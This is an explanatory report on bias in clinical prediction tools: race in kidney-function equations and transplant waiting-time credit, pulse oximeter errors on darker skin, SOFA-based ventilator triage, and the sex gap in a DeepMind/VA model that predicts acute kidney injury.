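Removing race from the creatinine equation in 2021 made its calibration within groups worse. The new equation is about as inaccurate for Black patients as the old one, but in the opposite direction. It is less accurate for everyone else, and the gap in error between the groups is more than twice as wide. Changing the share of Black people in the data used to fit the equation moved error from one group to the other without narrowing the gap.

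These results also complicate the usual account that the multiplier made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were. It did in the raw comparison, but after the team adjusted for differences in how the studies had measured GFR, the 2009 equation was accurate for Black participants and too low for the others. The gap of about 3 remained, so in both analyses a Black patient got a higher result than a white patient with the same kidney function.

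All three equations are imprecise for individuals. Between 85% and 90% of estimates fell within 30% of the measured rate. For a patient whose true GFR is 20, that range is 14 to 26. The test data also provide little evidence about Black patients near the transplant threshold, because only 14 of the 579 Black patients had a measured GFR below 30.

The choice between the equations is partly a choice of which error to accept. An estimate that is too low can bring earlier diagnosis, referral and transplant listing, but it can also lead a doctor to diagnose disease that isn't there or withhold a drug that is unsafe for people with poor kidney function. The new equation has the reverse effects for patients who aren't Black. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, objects that it would remove the diagnosis of chronic kidney disease from 5.51 million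 white and other non-Black adults. He argues that the old equation led to the same treatment for Black and non-Black patients with the same measured GFR. The table partly supports him, since the old equation came closer to equal treatment than either replacement but didn't achieve it.

Measuring cystatin C, another substance that the kidneys filter, avoids most of this dispute because its level needs no adjustment for race. Inker and colleagues found that equations using both creatinine and cystatin C, without race, were more accurate than the new creatinine equation and had a smaller gap between groups. More than 90% of the combined equations' estimates fell within 30% of the measured rate in both groups. A later meta-analysis, *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, found that equations combining the two markers had the same average error of 1.8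 in Black and non-Black people, though the estimate for Black people was imprecise. In England, *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* later found that the 2021 creatinine equation was less accurate in Black patients than in white patients, but that no equation including cystatin C showed this difference. Fewer laboratories run the cystatin C test, and in 2021 Inker and colleagues were still calling for faster and cheaper methods.

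The task force nevertheless recommended that all American laboratories switch to the 2021 creatinine equation immediately. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that, five years later, health systems have adopted it unevenly. Drug dosing has lagged as well. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a coalition of pharmacy organisations were still urging a nationwide move to race-free estimates for medication decisions.

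### Giving back waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplants, banned race-based estimates on 27 July 2022. The ban protected new patients but did not help people already waiting. OPTN therefore gave every kidney transplant programme a year from 5 January 2023 to search its whole waiting list for Black candidates who had lost waiting time because of these estimates (Poff, 2025, *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*). Programmes must still make this check for each new candidate.

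To claim the waiting time, a transplant programme must find an old test result that was above 20 with the race adjustment and would have been 20 or less without it (Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance, 2023). The man with a result of 20.9 would qualify. Many laboratories used to print one figure for Black patients and another for everyone else, and a report showing both is enough evidence.

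The American Kidney Fund's *Removing race from kidney tests increases Black patient transplants* describes Craig Merritt, who was on dialysis when he learned that he would be credited with four years of waiting time. He received a kidney a few days later.

Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published a national evaluation in JAMA Internal Medicine in March 2026. According to HealthDay (2026), they analysed records of 181,314 transplant candidates from January 2022 to June 2025. More than 21,000 Black candidates had received credit, gaining a median of 1.7 years. This is much longer than the half-year delay estimated earlier, probably because the credit runs from the first test that would have qualified a patient, and many patients joined a waiting list long after that test.

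Of the patients who received credit, 7,484 had a transplant during the study, but some of them would have had one anyway. A better measure of the policy's effect is the change in the transplant rate among Black candidates, which rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the policy began and then levelled off. This before-and-after comparison can't prove that the policy caused the rise, because other things changed over the same period. But waiting time affects only who receives kidneys from deceased donors, and transplants from living donors did not change significantly in either group, according to HCPLive (2026). A general improvement in care for Black patients would probably have raised both kinds of transplant.

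The transplant rate for other patients did not fall significantly. *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* (Oza, 2026) reports Khazanchi's suggestion that the growing supply of kidneys may explain this. Priority on a waiting list is relative, so if the supply had stayed the same, moving some people up would have meant longer waits for others. Commentators were less cautious and took the result as evidence that helping Black patients had not deprived anyone else of a kidney.

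The policy also missed many of the people it was meant for. Oza puts the share of Black candidates who received credit at 27%. *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026) reports that Jesse Schold, who studied the first year, found that 32% of Black candidates' listings were changed and that the share varied between transplant centres. Some of the remaining candidates had lost no waiting time, and some lacked proof that they had. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 274 Black patients at one centre were eligible for review. Of these, 109 received credit, 104 had no usable laboratory record, 26 had already had a transplant, 26 had left the list and nine had died.

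A patient without regular care has fewer old test results, and someone whose kidneys fail before any doctor notices may have none, so the credit goes mainly to Black patients who had better access to care. Khazanchi told Oza that the policy might therefore be making some inequities slightly worse. The care-management score depended on access to care in the same way.

The remedy also uses race as an input, because a programme reviews only candidates registered as Black or African American. A patient could lose years of credit through a clerical error in that field. In June 2025 OPTN's Minority Affairs Committee asked the board to require written procedures for confirming each candidate's race, searching for old test results and telling candidates the outcome. The results so far cover access to transplants, not survival, although OPTN (2024) also tracks deaths on the waiting list among Black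 candidates.

### Removing race from other calculators

Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones made the general case against race adjustments in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2020). One of their concerns was that an adjustment can put Black patients in a lower risk category and so reduce their access to screening or treatment. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson defend some adjustments in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024), but they accept much of the criticism. They agree that some adjustments rely on dubious data or come from racially biased beliefs, and that people have mistaken the effects of social conditions for biological differences.

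The old calculator for vaginal birth after caesarean is a common example of the use of race as an input. It estimated a woman's chance of delivering vaginally if she attempted labour, and it gave Black and Hispanic women a lower chance than otherwise similar white women. A doctor who saw the lower figure might recommend another caesarean, and fewer Black women would then attempt labour, for a reason unrelated to their own medical history. Its developers released a version without race or ethnicity in 2021.

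Spirometry, a test of how much air a person can blow out and how fast, had a problem closer to the kidney equation's. Laboratories compared each patient's result with a normal value for their age, sex and height, and used a lower value for Black people. Lung damage therefore looked less severe in Black patients, which could reduce a disabled Black worker's compensation. The American Thoracic Society recommended race-neutral values in 2023. That year the American Heart Association also released PREVENT, a set of equations that predict cardiovascular disease risk without using race. The earlier equations had separate versions for Black and white patients.

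Hospitals have also acted on their own. A group of Philadelphia health systems dropped race from the kidney and lung tests, the birth calculator and guidelines on anaemia in pregnancy, according to Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024). KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties are making the same change. Oza notes that dozens of tools still use race.

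### Two studies of colorectal cancer

Zink and colleagues studied a case in which omitting race from a prediction model had the effect that critics fear from including it. They used data on 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black, to predict who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years. One important input was self-reported family history of the disease.

Black participants developed the cancer slightly more often than white participants, but they were less likely to report a family history of it (5.9% vs. 8.4%) and more likely not to know their family history (7.2% vs. 4.4%). A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among white participants but made no detectable difference among Black participants.

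When a 55-year-old white woman has no family history of the disease on record, her parents and siblings usually never had it. A Black woman of the same age may have the same record because no doctor asked, or because her father died before anyone diagnosed him. A model without race treats the two records the same way, so it underestimates the Black woman's risk. A model that used race and weighted family history differently in each group made predictions that matched observed risk better in both. Black participants made up 74.4% of the higher-risk half under this model, compared with 66.1% under the model without race.

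The model's calibration improved, but its ability to rank Black patients by risk barely changed, with the AUROC rising from 0.608 to 0.611. Poor recording of family history may not explain all of the improvement, because Black patients also differ in their access to screening and in where they live. But the result held when the researchers added education, income and insurance to the model.

Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, reached a similar conclusion from more mixed results. They studied 4,230 patients in Southern California who had had surgery for colorectal cancer, and predicted whose cancer would return within three years. Patients above a 5% risk would count as needing closer follow-up, a low threshold chosen because missing a recurrence is much worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. The table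 shows the effect of adding race and ethnicity to the model, with net benefit as a percentage of the highest possible value in each group.

| Group | Recurrences missed | False alarms among patients without recurrence | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% → 7.9% | 69.1% → 64.1% | 62.7% → 60.4% |
| Black | 8.3% → 7.0% | 65.0% → 74.9% | 72.5% → 70.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% → 9.2% | 70.0% → 75.7% | 65.2% → 66.2% |
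| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% → 1.6% | 64.4% → 81.9% | 65.7% → 67.5% |

Adding race reduced missed recurrences in every minority group and clearly improved calibration for Black patients. But it caused more false alarms in those groups, and the net benefit for Black patients fell slightly. The groups were also small. About 75 Black patients had a recurrence, so the drop in the share missed, from 8.3% to 7.0%, amounts to roughly one person. For Hispanic patients, following everyone closely would have had a higher net benefit (67.5%) than using either model.

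Khor and colleagues also tried two more elaborate uses of race, letting each input's weight vary by group and building a separate model for each group. Both made calibration worse overall, probably because some groups had too few patients to support so many separate estimates.

### What the two sides disagree about

Critics of race adjustments point out that being Black doesn't itself raise creatinine or cause cancer. Defenders correctly reply that a predictor can be useful without being a cause, but a predictor that only stands in for a cause can fail when the model is used in a new population, as the kidney multiplier apparently did in Brazil. Relying on it can also discourage doctors from looking for the cause. The race term in Zink and colleagues' model is useful partly because clinics record Black patients' family histories badly, and it should become less useful if clinics start asking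 better questions. Zink and colleagues treat the adjustment as a way to cope with flawed data and want better data in the long run. For kidney function, cystatin C provides better data by replacing the race adjustment with a measurement.

Whether adjusting for race helps also depends on the quality of the data. If an input is less reliable for one group, a model can use race to give that input less weight. But race can make things worse when the label is wrong. Adding race to the care-management score would have helped it predict that Black patients cost less, so it would have ranked them even lower at the same level of illness.

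Another disagreement is about who gains from a higher estimated risk, and it explains much of why the examples point in different directions. The kidney multiplier and the old lung values made Black patients look healthier, so removing these adjustments made more Black patients eligible for care. In the colorectal screening model, including race raises Black patients' estimated risk, so removing it would mean fewer of them are recommended for screening. But a higher estimate doesn't always help the patient. Race-neutral lung values may help a Black miner get compensation, but they could also lead a surgeon to judge him too weak for lung cancer surgery.

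The effect on patients also depends on how many decisions an adjustment changes. Coots and colleagues have argued that leaving race out often does less harm than the errors in predicted risk suggest. Most patients are far enough from the threshold that either model leads to the same decision, and those whose decision changes are close to it, where the benefits and harms of treatment almost cancel out. In terms of net benefit, treating someone is worth

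(risk − threshold) / (1 − threshold).

With a treatment threshold of 5%, treating a patient at 25% risk is worth twenty times as much as treating one at 6%. If a model without race puts the second patient at 4%, she goes untreated but loses little on average. Consistent with this, Khor and colleagues found that adding race changed the error rates considerably but moved overall net benefit only from 65.4% to 64.6%.

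The argument holds only if treatment stops being worthwhile at the threshold, which is not true of the transplant threshold. A man with an eGFR of 20.9 needs a kidney almost as much as a man at 20, but only the man at 20 can start to build up waiting time. He could therefore lose months of priority if his estimate is one point too high, and even a small bias can do serious harm when a cutoff is used to ration something scarce.

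Developers could settle many of these questions for their own models by testing versions with and without race in each group. But Rountree and colleagues reviewed 45 prominent papers on models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19, and found that only 16 made even the simpler check of how well the model performed in different subgroups. In *Mitigating Racial And Ethnic Bias And Advancing Health Equity In Clinical Algorithms*, Cary, Zink and colleagues (2023) found studies that supported removing race and others that supported keeping it, and concluded that the decision has to be made separately for each tool.

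## Pulse oximeters, organ-failure scores and the rationing of ventilators

Pulse oximeters, the fingertip clips that estimate blood oxygen, can give wrong readings, and the errors tend to make patients with darker skin look healthier than they are. This is measurement bias in an input, unlike the dispute over kidney equations, which is about how to interpret an accurate blood test. The bias carries over into any triage rule or risk model that uses the reading. During the COVID-19 pandemic, oximeter readings helped decide who went to hospital. Many American hospitals also planned to ration ventilators using an organ-failure score with a different error, which made Black patients look less likely to survive than they were.

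### Estimating oxygen from light

Oxygen saturation is the percentage of haemoglobin, the blood's oxygen-carrying protein, that has oxygen attached. It is usually above 95% in healthy people. The most accurate way to measure it is to draw blood from an artery and analyse it in a co-oximeter. This hurts and takes time, so staff use a pulse oximeter for most patients.

The clip shines red light (660 nanometres) and infrared light (940 nanometres) through the finger. Haemoglobin absorbs different amounts of each depending on whether it is carrying oxygen, as *Skin tone and clinical dataset from a prospective trial* explains. Each heartbeat pushes fresh blood into the finger's arteries, so the light that gets through has a small pulsing part, which comes from arterial blood, and a large steady part, which depends on skin, bone and veins as well. The device calculates

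R = (pulsing red / steady red) / (pulsing infrared / steady infrared)

and converts R into a saturation using measurements from volunteers. A common textbook approximation is saturation = 110 − 25R, so an R of 0.80 gives 90%.

Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs a steady amount of light, so dividing the pulsing part of the signal by the steady part should cancel its effect, but in practice some of the effect remains. One proposed reason is that the red light covers a narrow band of wavelengths, and melanin absorbs more of the shorter ones. The light that reaches the blood then has a slightly longer wavelength on average, and haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs less of it, so the blood looks better oxygenated than it is. If this lowers R, the red-to-infrared ratio, from 0.80 to 0.74, the reading rises from 90% to 91.5%. A manufacturer could correct for this during calibration, but only by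 including enough volunteers with dark skin.

### How often oximeters miss low oxygen

In 2020 a team at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes of them. Among readings of 92% to 96%, which would reassure many doctors, they counted how often the true saturation was below 88%. Doctors call this occult hypoxaemia, or undetected low oxygen. The records came from patients on supplemental oxygen at the team's own hospital and from intensive care patients at 178 hospitals.

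| Readings of 92% to 96% with a true saturation below 88% | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, January to July 2020 | 88 of 749 (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 (3.6%) |
| 178 hospitals, 2014 to 2015 | 160 of 939 (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 (6.2%) |

Undetected low oxygen was about three times as common in Black patients in both sets of records. Adjusting the Michigan figures for age, sex and how well the patient's circulation was working barely changed them. But the team relied on recorded race, which is a rough guide to skin colour, and the data included only patients ill enough to need an arterial sample.

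Later studies of hospital records found the same pattern in other patients. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* examined general wards in the Veterans Health Administration, where patients are less ill than in intensive care, and again found more undetected low oxygen in Black patients. Their readings were also less consistent, so a reading that matched an arterial sample earlier in the day was a less reliable guide to whether the next one would be accurate. The gap was narrower in *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, a study of 1,061 patients in which 9.6% of Black children's readings and 5.8% of white children's missed low oxygen. A systematic review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, concluded that Asian, Latino and Indigenous patients probably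 also have more undetected low oxygen than white patients, but less than Black patients.

### Studies that measured skin tone

Two recent studies recruited patients in advance and measured their skin colour with a spectrophotometer, a handheld instrument that records how skin reflects light. Both found smaller average oximeter errors than the Michigan results might suggest.

EquiOx followed 631 intensive care patients in San Francisco. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025), the typical reading was 1.7 percentage points too low overall, and too low in every skin colour group. After adjustment, readings were only 0.5 points higher for dark skin than for light skin. About 20% of readings were too high, and a disproportionate share of these came from patients with dark skin.

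The larger study tested five cheap fingertip oximeters that England's National Health Service had given to COVID patients to use at home. For *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) recruited 903 patients on ventilators in 24 intensive care units, deliberately including many with darker skin. Staff put two of the devices on the patient's fingers and recorded the readings just before each routine arterial sample. At the same true saturation, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin, depending on the device.

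Small errors in oximeter readings can matter because the health service had told patients at home to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or lower. Among patients with a true saturation of 92% or less, the device showed a reading above 94% between 1.2% and 26.9% of the time for light-skinned patients and between 7.6% and 62.2% of the time for dark-skinned patients, depending on the model. The rate was at least 2.3 times as high for dark-skinned patients on every device, and 7.1 times as high on one.

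A hypothetical example shows how such a small shift can do this. Suppose that when true saturation is 92%, a device's readings for light-skinned patients are normally distributed with an average of 93% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. About 25% of those readings will be above 94%. If dark skin adds 1.5 points to each reading, the average rises to 94.5% and about 63% of readings will be above 94%. The increase is this large because a shift of just one standard deviation moves the average from below 94% to above it.

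Martin and colleagues also found that false alarms became less common as skin got darker. All five devices read too low at high saturations and too high at low ones. Readings shifted upward on darker skin, which made them more accurate for well-oxygenated patients and less accurate for patients with dangerously low oxygen. Light-skinned patients are more likely to get oxygen they don't need, which matters but is usually less serious than leaving low oxygen untreated.

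Earlier prospective studies had conflicting results. Martin and colleagues cite a study of 394 intensive care patients that found larger errors with darker skin, and another of 400 patients that found no effect. Researchers in both studies judged skin colour by eye. The newer results are based on a more reliable assessment of skin colour, but they come from critically ill patients, who often have poor circulation in their fingers. Poor circulation makes the skin-tone error worse, so the devices may be more accurate for people at home.

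### From a wrong reading to a delayed decision

Hospitals often combine oxygen readings with other measurements in an early-warning score. In NEWS2, which the Royal College of Physicians published in 2017, a saturation of 96% or more earns no points, 94% to 95% earns one, 92% to 93% earns two, and anything lower earns three. A hypothetical woman with pneumonia whose true saturation is 93% but whose oximeter reads 94% would therefore get one point for oxygen saturation instead of two.

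| Measurement | Points at her true saturation | Points at the oximeter reading |
|---|---|---|
| 22 breaths a minute | 2 | 2 |
| Pulse of 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Oxygen saturation | 2 (93%) | 1 (94%) |
| Blood pressure, temperature and alertness normal, no extra oxygen | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 4 |

A score of 5 requires an urgent review by a clinician and checks at least every hour. With a score of 4, a nurse decides whether to escalate care, and the next check may be four to six hours away. An error of one percentage point, which is within the range that Martin and colleagues measured, could therefore delay her next assessment by several hours. A model that predicts deterioration from the same chart would reproduce the error, and its developers couldn't detect it from the chart.

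Oximeter errors can also affect the diagnosis of sleep apnoea. Doctors grade the condition by counting how often breathing is interrupted at night, and they often count an interruption only if the oximeter shows a drop in oxygen. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that this method detected roughly 20% fewer of the interruptions visible in airflow recordings in Black participants than in white participants. Black patients could therefore get a milder diagnosis than white patients with the same breathing interruptions.

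It is harder to establish how much treatment patients lose. *Skin tone corrected pulse oximetry models* cites earlier work linking the error to less supplemental oxygen and to later diagnosis and treatment of COVID-19. But the systematic review found too few comparable studies to draw firm conclusions about clinical effects. Most studies showed separately that Black patients have more undetected low oxygen and that patients with undetected low oxygen do worse. The second finding doesn't prove that the missed reading caused the harm, because those patients may have been sicker. The review reports "suggestive" evidence that Black patients with undetected low oxygen get worse treatment than white patients with the same problem. That seems a fair description of the evidence on the size of the harm, although it would be surprising if wrong readings never delayed care.

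One old suggestion was to aim for a higher reading in Black patients. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* describes a study in which a target of 92% reliably indicated enough oxygen in white patients, while Black patients needed a target of 95%. This other race adjustment would overcorrect for a Black patient with light skin and fail to correct for a dark-skinned patient from South India. Martin and colleagues found that the error also varies too much between devices for any single rule to work. They advise doctors to pay more attention to trends than to single readings, which helps if the error stays fairly constant in one patient.

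### The accuracy test and the regulators

Regulators judge oximeters mainly by a figure called A_RMS, the square root of the average squared error. It combines the average error with the scatter:

A_RMS = √(average error² + scatter²).

The invented device's A_RMS is √(1² + 1.5²) = 1.8 points for light-skinned patients and √(2.5² + 1.5²) = 2.9 points for dark-skinned patients. Both are below 3 points, the limit that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used for fingertip devices, even though the device misses 25% of low readings in light-skinned patients and 63% in dark-skinned patients. In real data, Martin and colleagues found that miss rates differed sharply by skin tone while A_RMS showed no consistent pattern. The international standard relies on A_RMS alone and requires tests on only ten people, with no rule about their skin tone.

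The FDA warned in 2021 that skin pigmentation can affect pulse oximeter readings, and held expert meetings in 2022 and 2024. In January 2025 it issued draft guidance to replace its 2013 rules, according to FDA's *Pulse Oximeters*. Under the draft, manufacturers would test at least 150 people with a range of skin tones and compare average error across those tones. MedTech Dive reports that a device could carry a prominent statement on its label if it performed comparably across skin tones.

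The guidance is still a draft, and even a final version would only make recommendations. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA put the final version on its second-tier list for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, which covers documents the agency publishes if it has the resources.

The draft may also be too lenient. At the saturations Martin and colleagues studied, it would accept a difference of 1.5 points in average error across a wide range of skin tones. That is as large as the worst gap they found, and the devices they tested missed low oxygen far more often in dark-skinned patients. Limiting the difference in miss rates at the thresholds doctors use would address the problem more directly, but testing it would require many more people with low oxygen.

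Tests of individual devices give mixed results. Martin and colleagues describe a laboratory study of 11 fingertip oximeters on healthy volunteers breathing low-oxygen air. Nine performed worse on the people with the darkest skin, and five had an A_RMS above 3 points. Manufacturers report better figures for newer hospital equipment. According to Sleep Review, Masimo announced that its technology had missed no cases of low oxygen among 50 intensive care patients with various skin tones, and that a trial of 502 patients would follow. The larger trial matters more, because zero misses among 50 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. In July 2026 the FDA cleared a Philips sensor with a reported A_RMS of 1.6% "across diverse skin tones" (Pennic, 2026, *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*). That figure is good, but A_RMS alone can't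 rule out a gap in miss rates. Medtronic has won clearance for a processor designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones.

### Deciding who gets a ventilator

Early in the pandemic, American states and hospitals revised their crisis standards of care, the plans for rationing intensive care when there isn't enough for everyone. The plans gave priority to patients with the best chance of survival, and most used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score to estimate that chance. SOFA gives 0 to 4 points for each of six things: breathing, blood pressure, liver function, kidney function, blood clotting and consciousness. The total ranges from 0 (no sign of organ failure) to 24 (the worst).

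The kidney points are based on creatinine, with no adjustment for race. A level of 1.2 to 1.9 milligrams per decilitre earns one point, and 2.0 to 3.4 earns two. Under the 2009 kidney equation, a Black man's creatinine is 13% higher than that of a white man of the same age and kidney function. If the white man's level is 1.8, the Black man's is about 2.03, so he gets an extra point. If each also has four points from other organs, their totals are 5 and 6, and Pennsylvania's plan would have put the white man in the top priority group and the Black man in the second.

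*Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the score predicts death equally well for Black and white patients. It used records of 95,549 intensive care patients, some with more than one stay, at 118 hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Scores were distributed almost identically in the two groups, but Black patients were less likely to die at a given score. In the top priority group under Pennsylvania's triage rules, 2.7% of Black patients' stays ended in death, compared with 3.8% of white patients'.

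The team then raised the cutoffs for Black patients by two points, the change needed to give those eligible for care the same death rate as eligible white patients after accounting for differences between hospitals. The table shows how many of the 16,688 stays by Black patients would have gained priority, which the team treats as the number the original cutoffs wrongly ranked lower. Of the four priority groups, only the top one gets care in a severe shortage, the top two in an intermediate one, and the top three in a mild one.

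| Plan | Scores in the top group | Severe shortage | Intermediate shortage | Mild shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 0 to 5 | 2,601 (15.6%) | 1,086 (6.5%) | 379 (2.3%) |
| New York | 0 to 7 | 1,501 (9.0%) | 379 (2.3%) | only three groups |
| Maryland | 0 to 8 | 1,086 (6.5%) | 379 (2.3%) | none |

The largest figure probably overstates the problem. It comes from equalising the average death rate among everyone eligible, which doesn't show whether each excluded patient was as likely to survive as the people admitted instead. The 2,601 stays are those of Black patients who scored 6 or 7, and Miller and colleagues' counts imply that 9.4% of them ended in death. The rate for white patients with the same scores was 11.1%, so patients with unequal risks did receive the same scores. But 9.4% is well above the 3.8% average for white patients in the top group. Many of these Black patients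 had a stronger claim to priority than white patients with the same score, but a weaker one than most of the patients ranked above them.

Ashana, Anesi and colleagues (2021), in *Equitably Allocating Resources During Crises*, studied 113,158 patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals, including 27,644 Black patients. SOFA predicted too many deaths among Black patients and too few among white patients. In a simulation, this error wrongly kept 9.4% of all Black patients out of the top priority group. These patients made up 81% of the Black patients in the lower groups, according to Penn LDI's *Racial Bias in Mortality Prediction Scores*, a summary by one of the researchers. LAPS2, a more accurate score based on laboratory tests, had errors in the same direction. Dropping creatinine from SOFA reduced the racial error, and Miller and colleagues found that Black patients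 survived more often than white patients with the same kidney points. Creatinine explains only part of the gap, though, and Black patients survived less often than white patients with the same blood-clotting points.

### Age as an explanation

Neither study included many COVID patients, although COVID was the reason for the plans. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* (Roy, Showstark and colleagues, 2021) examined 2,554 people hospitalized with COVID in the Yale New Haven system in 2020. Within a day of admission, 19% of Black patients had reached a SOFA score of 6 or more, compared with 13% of white patients. Yet 11% of the Black patients died, compared with 15% of the white patients.

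The Black patients were also much younger, with a median age of 62 versus 75. Once the researchers adjusted for age, other illnesses and the score itself, the two groups had similar odds of death. SOFA does not include age, so it will underestimate a younger group's chances of survival, whatever its race. In *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality*, age alone predicted deaths from COVID better than SOFA did, and only 33% of patients who scored 6 or more died.

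Adding age to the score helps somewhat. In the main dataset of *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, 20.5% of Black patients on life support died. SOFA alone predicted 23.6%, and SOFA with age predicted 22.7%. For white patients, adding age raised the prediction from 22.9% to 24.6%, closer to the actual 25.9%. But it would also move older people of every race down the list, and some planners had left age out deliberately. Age doesn't fully explain the racial difference, which shrank but didn't disappear in Miller and colleagues' data after they adjusted for age, other illnesses and diagnosis.

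It is not known how many deaths the score would have caused. OR Manager's *Editor's Note* describes a simulation with 498 intensive care patients at six hospitals, in which 15.2% of Black patients and 8.1% of others fell into the lowest priority group. Giving ventilators only to the highest priority group would have raised deaths by 43.9% among Black patients and 28.6% among the others. But Yale New Haven never activated its rationing plan, and Penn LDI reported in a spring 2021 summary that no hospital had yet needed to. The studies are good evidence that the score misjudged Black patients' chances of survival, but they don't show that anyone lost a ventilator because of it.

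### Too healthy for help, too sick to save

The oximeter error understates illness and the SOFA error overstates it. Both can deprive a Black patient of care, because home monitoring directs care to people who look sick, while the crisis plans directed it to people who looked likely to live. For example, a man with COVID might get a reading of 95% from his home oximeter when his true saturation is 92%. He looks too well to need a doctor and stays in bed for two more days. By the time he reaches intensive care, his kidney function has worsened, his creatinine adds a point to his SOFA score, and he looks too ill to justify the use of a ventilator.

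The errors can also offset each other within one score. SOFA's breathing points are meant to come from an arterial blood sample, but hospitals and researchers can estimate them from oxygen saturation when there isn't one. An oximeter that reads too high then lowers a dark-skinned patient's SOFA score and raises his priority for a ventilator, which partly offsets the effect of creatinine on his score. If a hospital bought more accurate oximeters and kept the same rationing plan, some of its Black patients would get lower priority.

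## A kidney-injury model trained mostly on men, and patients who are never tested

In 2019 DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, and the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) published a model that warns of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to two days ahead. About 94% of the patients in its data were men, and it missed a larger share of cases in women than in men. Researchers at the University of Michigan tried to correct this by adding women's records, which helped in their own hospital but not among veterans. Adding records helps even less when doctors test one group less often, because untested patients usually enter the data as healthy.

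### Two days' warning

Doctors diagnose acute kidney injury mainly from a rise in creatinine, but by then the damage is often hard to reverse. *A clinically applicable approach to continuous prediction of future acute kidney injury* (Tomašev, Glorot and colleagues, 2019) describes a model meant to give doctors time to act. The model used the records of 703,782 veterans and continuously updated each patient's risk of kidney injury over the next 48 hours. According to a 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence for precision nephrology*, it predicted 55.8% of the cases that developed in hospital and ranked patients by risk with an AUROC of 0.921.

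The model's sensitivity was 44.8% in women and 56.0% in men. Some of that gap might appear even in a well-calibrated model, because women veterans develop kidney injury less often than men. The figures come from Cao's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models*, which includes a study first published in 2022. Cao adds that the VA had not put the model into use, so the gap had not affected any patient's care.

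### Rebuilding the model and adding women

DeepMind never released its model, so Cao's team approximated it. The VA's computers couldn't train the main version efficiently, so the team used a simpler one from the original paper, made of decision trees that each correct the errors of the trees before them. Their data came from 278,813 veterans at 118 hospitals. Every six hours, the rebuilt model estimated each patient's risk of each stage of kidney injury over the next 48 hours. In stage 1, creatinine has risen by at least 0.3 milligrams per decilitre or to 1.5 times its usual level. In stage 3, it has more than tripled or reached 4.0 milligrams per decilitre, and the most severe cases need dialysis.

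The team tested the model on veterans left out of its training and on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, where women accounted for half of the 165,359 stays. They then kept the original 160 trees, added ten more trained on a fifth of the Michigan stays, and tested the expanded model on both groups again. The table gives the AUROC.

| | Women veterans | Men veterans | Michigan women | Michigan men |
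|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kidney injury, original model | 0.794 | 0.819 | 0.848 | 0.844 |
| Any kidney injury, extended model | 0.789 | 0.818 | 0.854 | 0.849 |
| Stage 3 or worse, original model | 0.711 | 0.839 | 0.763 | 0.827 |
| Stage 3 or worse, extended model | 0.691 | 0.828 | 0.855 | 0.886 |

For kidney injury of any stage, the original model was slightly less accurate for women than for men among veterans, and about equally accurate for both sexes in Michigan. The gap between the sexes was larger for severe injury. The ten extra trees roughly halved that gap in Michigan, from 0.064 to 0.030, and made the model more accurate for both sexes, but among veterans the gap grew from 0.128 to 0.138.

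The original model also overestimated women veterans' risk of kidney injury compared with men's. Overestimating risk normally produces extra warnings, so this can't easily explain why DeepMind's version missed more women.

### Whether the shortage of women explains the gap

Only 94 women in the VA dataset developed stage 3 injury or worse during their stay, compared with 2,150 men. About 60 of those women would have been in the training data, which is very few for a model with 1,467 inputs. By contrast, a fifth of the veterans were Black, and Cao found no comparable gap between racial groups. Both facts suggest that how well the model works for a group depends on how well the training data represents it.

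Cao nevertheless concludes that the shortage of women can't be the whole explanation, because training on a balanced population should have narrowed the gap among veterans too. In the University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works*, she says the result "surprised us to some extent". Women veterans might differ from Michigan's women patients, so the team selected a sample of Michigan women who resembled them in age, race, chronic kidney disease and heart failure. For severe injury, the extended model's AUROC in this sample was 0.856, almost the same as for Michigan women in general. Cao therefore suspects that the VA treats or monitors women differently.

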